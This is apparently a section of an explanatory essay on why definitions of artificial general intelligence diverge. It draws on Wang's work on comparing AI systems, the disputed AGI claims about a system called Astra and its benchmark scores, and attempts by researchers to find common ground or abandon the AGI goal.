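Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it makes no sense to ask which of two systems is more intelligent if their designers meant very different things by intelligence. The strongest version of this claim is that the definitions are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for judging between them, but many disagreements about AGI have more ordinary causes.

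#### Different objects

People often disagree because they are talking about different systems. Shortly after the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The company said a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the proof. OpenAI's systems could qualify as AGI taken together even if no single one does.

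The harness creates the same difficulty within a single product. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from two systems that use the same model with different memories. A definition that does not specify what counts as part of the system lets people choose the score they like.

#### Different evidence

People who agree on which system to assess may still accept different evidence. A brain modeller looks for internal activity that matches the brain's, which an employer has no reason to care about. Chen and colleagues accept medals and exam results as evidence of general intelligence, while Marcus wants evidence of open-ended learning.

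Wang finds more overlap between the definitions than his main argument suggests, because supporters of every type, except perhaps structure, still use tasks to test a system's intelligence. He calls such tests their "greatest common factor". The same result can therefore be useful to people who disagree about what it proves. From a record of every move in an ARC-AGI-3 game, someone who cares about capability can see whether the system won, Chollet can see how much experience it needed, and a psychologist could look for mistakes that people also make.

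No single test is likely to satisfy everyone. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test". Wang similarly argues that every choice of problems introduces some bias, so each test adds evidence about a system's intelligence but none is conclusive.

#### Different ways of combining results

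A definition that covers many abilities also needs a rule for combining them. Marcus and Brundage require success at any eight of ten tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on all ten of their components. Even the choice of average can change a score from 57 to 0, as it did for GPT-5.

Averaging Astra's published scores would be worse. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on computer use, 59.3 per cent on professional tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows. The average of about 68 per cent is meaningless because nobody has established that a percentage point on the mathematics test is worth the same as one on the others. Adding another mathematics test could also raise the average without any change in Astra.

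A system's result also depends on the pass mark. A system that completes each of ten tasks on 90 per cent of its attempts passes all ten if the mark is 85 per cent, but none if it is 95 per cent. Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by a precise rule, but the weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

#### Words that change meaning

The word "learning" makes the definitions especially hard to compare. Wang shows this with a curve, S(t), a system's ability to solve problems at time *t*. Its slope, S′(t), is the rate at which that ability changes.

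- In ordinary computation, S(t) is constant and S′(t) is zero. A calculator is no better at multiplication after a year of use.
- In machine learning, as researchers usually define it, S(t) rises during training and then levels off, so S′(t) falls towards zero.
- In what Wang calls adaptation, S(t) never has to level off, and S′(t) stays roughly constant.

In these terms, S(t) is skill, and S′(t) is closer to what Wang means by intelligence. Suppose one system's score on a test rises from 80 to 82 in a month while another's rises from 10 to 40. The first system ends with more skill, but the second has improved by 30 points instead of 2. It is impossible to tell from the final scores alone which system learned faster.

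The slope is also difficult to measure fairly. The first 30 points on a test may be much easier to gain than the last 2, and no system can keep improving at a constant rate on a test with a maximum score of 100. The measured slope also depends on which problems the tester chose. Wang's approach therefore changes what people should compare, but they still need to agree on a test.

The different meanings of "learning" explain some of the disagreement about Astra. Forrester's analysts say Astra learns because it improves within a session. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions Astra needs to master a new game. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system remembers something the next day, and Wang wants learning that never has to stop. Astra could learn in one of these senses but not another. If everyone replaced "learning" with a description of what the system does and for how long, they could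 agree on the facts.

"General" has become ambiguous too. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of performance. To him, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely hold a conversation. He argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because predicting the next word in any text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system able to do it can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, who builds cognitive architectures, focuses instead on how efficiently a system acquires that range. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet.

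Some disagreements would remain even if the language were clearer. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on what a model can do and how much text it needed, and still disagree about which of these facts matters more. Wang notes that competing theories are normal in science, but that researchers in other fields at least agree on which problems to study. The term "incommensurable" fits best here, because researchers who agree on all the facts can still lack a shared standard for choosing a goal.

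### Attempts to find common ground

Researchers tried to agree on a common path to artificial general intelligence at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. Sam Adams, Itamar Arel and colleagues, whose approaches ranged from logic to robotics, published the results in 2012 as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results.

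"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" (Adams et al., 2012) adopts a pragmatic goal based on Nilsson's employment test and lists features that environments, tasks and systems should have. It then proposes seven scenarios as milestones, including learning to play many different video games, learning what a child learns at preschool, understanding a text, and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A research group could choose the scenario that suited its approach and still see how its work related to work on the others.

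This was progress, because people with rival theories agreed on a rough goal and some useful tests. But they did not produce a detailed common measure, and said that human intelligence was too varied to make one practical. The scenarios also don't establish which of two systems is closer to AGI when each has reached a different milestone, such as a robot that makes excellent coffee and a program that understands novels. Fourteen years later, the AGI Society still found no generally accepted test.

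In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper by contributors including Chollet, Legg and Laird. The exchange made their differences clearer, but the contributors did not agree on a definition. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recommended John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued that intelligence is not one thing.

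The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport raised a more basic objection, that Wang had defined "intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence", and that his proposal was really a theory of intelligence. Rapaport proposed defining AI as computational cognition, a field that studies how much of cognition a computer can carry out. On this view, proving that no computer can have some mental ability would be a success for AI, even though it would be a setback for someone trying to build AGI.

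Rapaport's distinction between a definition and a theory matters when comparing definitions of intelligence. Suppose Wang and Hutter disagree about whether AIXI, which has unlimited time, is intelligent. If intelligence means adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, AIXI is not intelligent by definition, and no experiment could change that. Evidence could settle their disagreement only if they first agreed on a description of intelligence and then argued over what produces it.

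Wang kept his definition in his response to the commentaries. He can reasonably defend this, because a neutral description may be too vague for an engineer to build from. His requirement that a definition resemble common usage also provides some neutral ground, since nearly everyone in the debate would count ordinary people as intelligent and exclude a pocket calculator. A theory that got these cases wrong would lose support on all sides, but people whose theories get them right can still disagree about Astra.

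### Giving up the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should stop trying to agree. Their 2025 paper describes six traps that they believe talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is the "goal lottery", in which funding and hype determine which goals researchers pursue, regardless of their merits. A third, "generality debt", is the habit of putting off difficult decisions about what a system is for, on the assumption that a general system will eventually do everything.

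The other three traps concern bad science, values and exclusion. Vague goals make it easier to publish weak experiments, since almost any result can count as progress. Treating AGI as a purely technical target hides choices about what society should value. Calling it the field's main goal also shuts out people from other disciplines and communities who might have chosen different goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting specific goals, pursuing several approaches at once, and having a wider range of people decide what is worth building.

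The reaction to Astra illustrates the first trap. Brockman and Huang both announced AGI without defining it, and readers could easily have thought they were reporting the same event. Wang's conclusion that AI is several fields under one name also supports the proposal, although he wants to keep working on general intelligence. He could still study adaptation under limited resources without calling it the goal of the whole field.

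Researchers who replaced "AGI" with a narrower goal would still have to choose a level of description. To build "a reliable assistant for nurses", they would have to decide which tasks it covers, whether its tools count as part of it, and how many errors are acceptable. These decisions are easier for a narrow goal because nurses can say what they need. But a broad term is of some use for asking whether one system could learn many jobs, a question that separate goals for nursing and accounting might leave out.

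In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested a more optimistic explanation, that definitions diverge because AGI is near. Similarly, whether "arriving in London" means crossing the city boundary or reaching a particular station makes no difference to someone on another continent, but it matters to someone on a train in the suburbs because the two happen at different times.

Legg and Hutter had already collected about 70 definitions of intelligence by 2007, so the nearness of AGI can't explain why the definitions differ. It can explain why the differences started to matter. In 2007 no machine came close to meeting most definitions of human-level intelligence, so people could disagree about what it meant and still agree on whether a machine had it. By 2026 they disagreed about whether the same machine had it. This is evidence that AGI is near under only some of the definitions.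 A human brain emulation is probably still decades away, and Astra's performance at mathematics or video games doesn't by itself bring it any closer.
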